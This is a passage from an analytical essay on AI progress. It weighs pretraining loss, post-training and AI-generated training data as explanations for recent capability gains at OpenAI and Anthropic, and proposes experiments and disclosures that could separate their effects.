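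Anthropic's claims about what caused its models' gains are hard to check. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company crediting human research for an earlier jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic withheld the details.

### What pretraining loss can separate

OpenAI's data help separate pretraining from everything that follows it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models on a fixed set of its own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct next token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that produced major results in mathematics scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47% for the correct token.

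OpenAI measures this number on the base model, so reinforcement learning and other later training don't affect it. Kaplan compares it with scores on the AECI index measured after all training.

| | Pretraining loss (approximate) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining loss, about as much as Anthropic's models gained in 18 months at their earlier rate. This is consistent with Branwen's claim about o1 and o3. But the 22 points combine the effects of reinforcement learning, any data inherited from earlier models, and the longer reasoning o3 writes before answering. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to give GPT-4o a scaffold that uses as much computation as o3, then train two versions of o3, one with o1's solutions and one without.

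Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) estimates that scores at a fixed base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Post-training and more computation per answer therefore contributed a great deal, but the estimate doesn't separate their effects. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models.

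OpenAI's pretraining began improving faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Distilling scaffolded runs after pretraining can't directly produce this change, but the loop could have contributed indirectly if earlier models wrote some of the pretraining text or helped improve the training methods.

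Human research that arrived all at once, followed by larger training runs, is a more ordinary explanation that could account for the curve in OpenAI's chart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the company's president described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. The chart shows dates, not training computation, so readers can't tell from it whether training runs became larger or more efficient.

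Larger training runs seem a less likely explanation at Anthropic. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. It is unclear whether that figure includes the computation used to generate training data.

Laboratories could publish more useful figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI performs and how a company divides its computation. A separate entry for generating training data would show how much computation a laboratory uses for the loop. Measuring the loop's effect would take a controlled experiment that trains two models from the same base with the same code and total computation, but only one of them on the scaffolded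 outputs of its predecessor.
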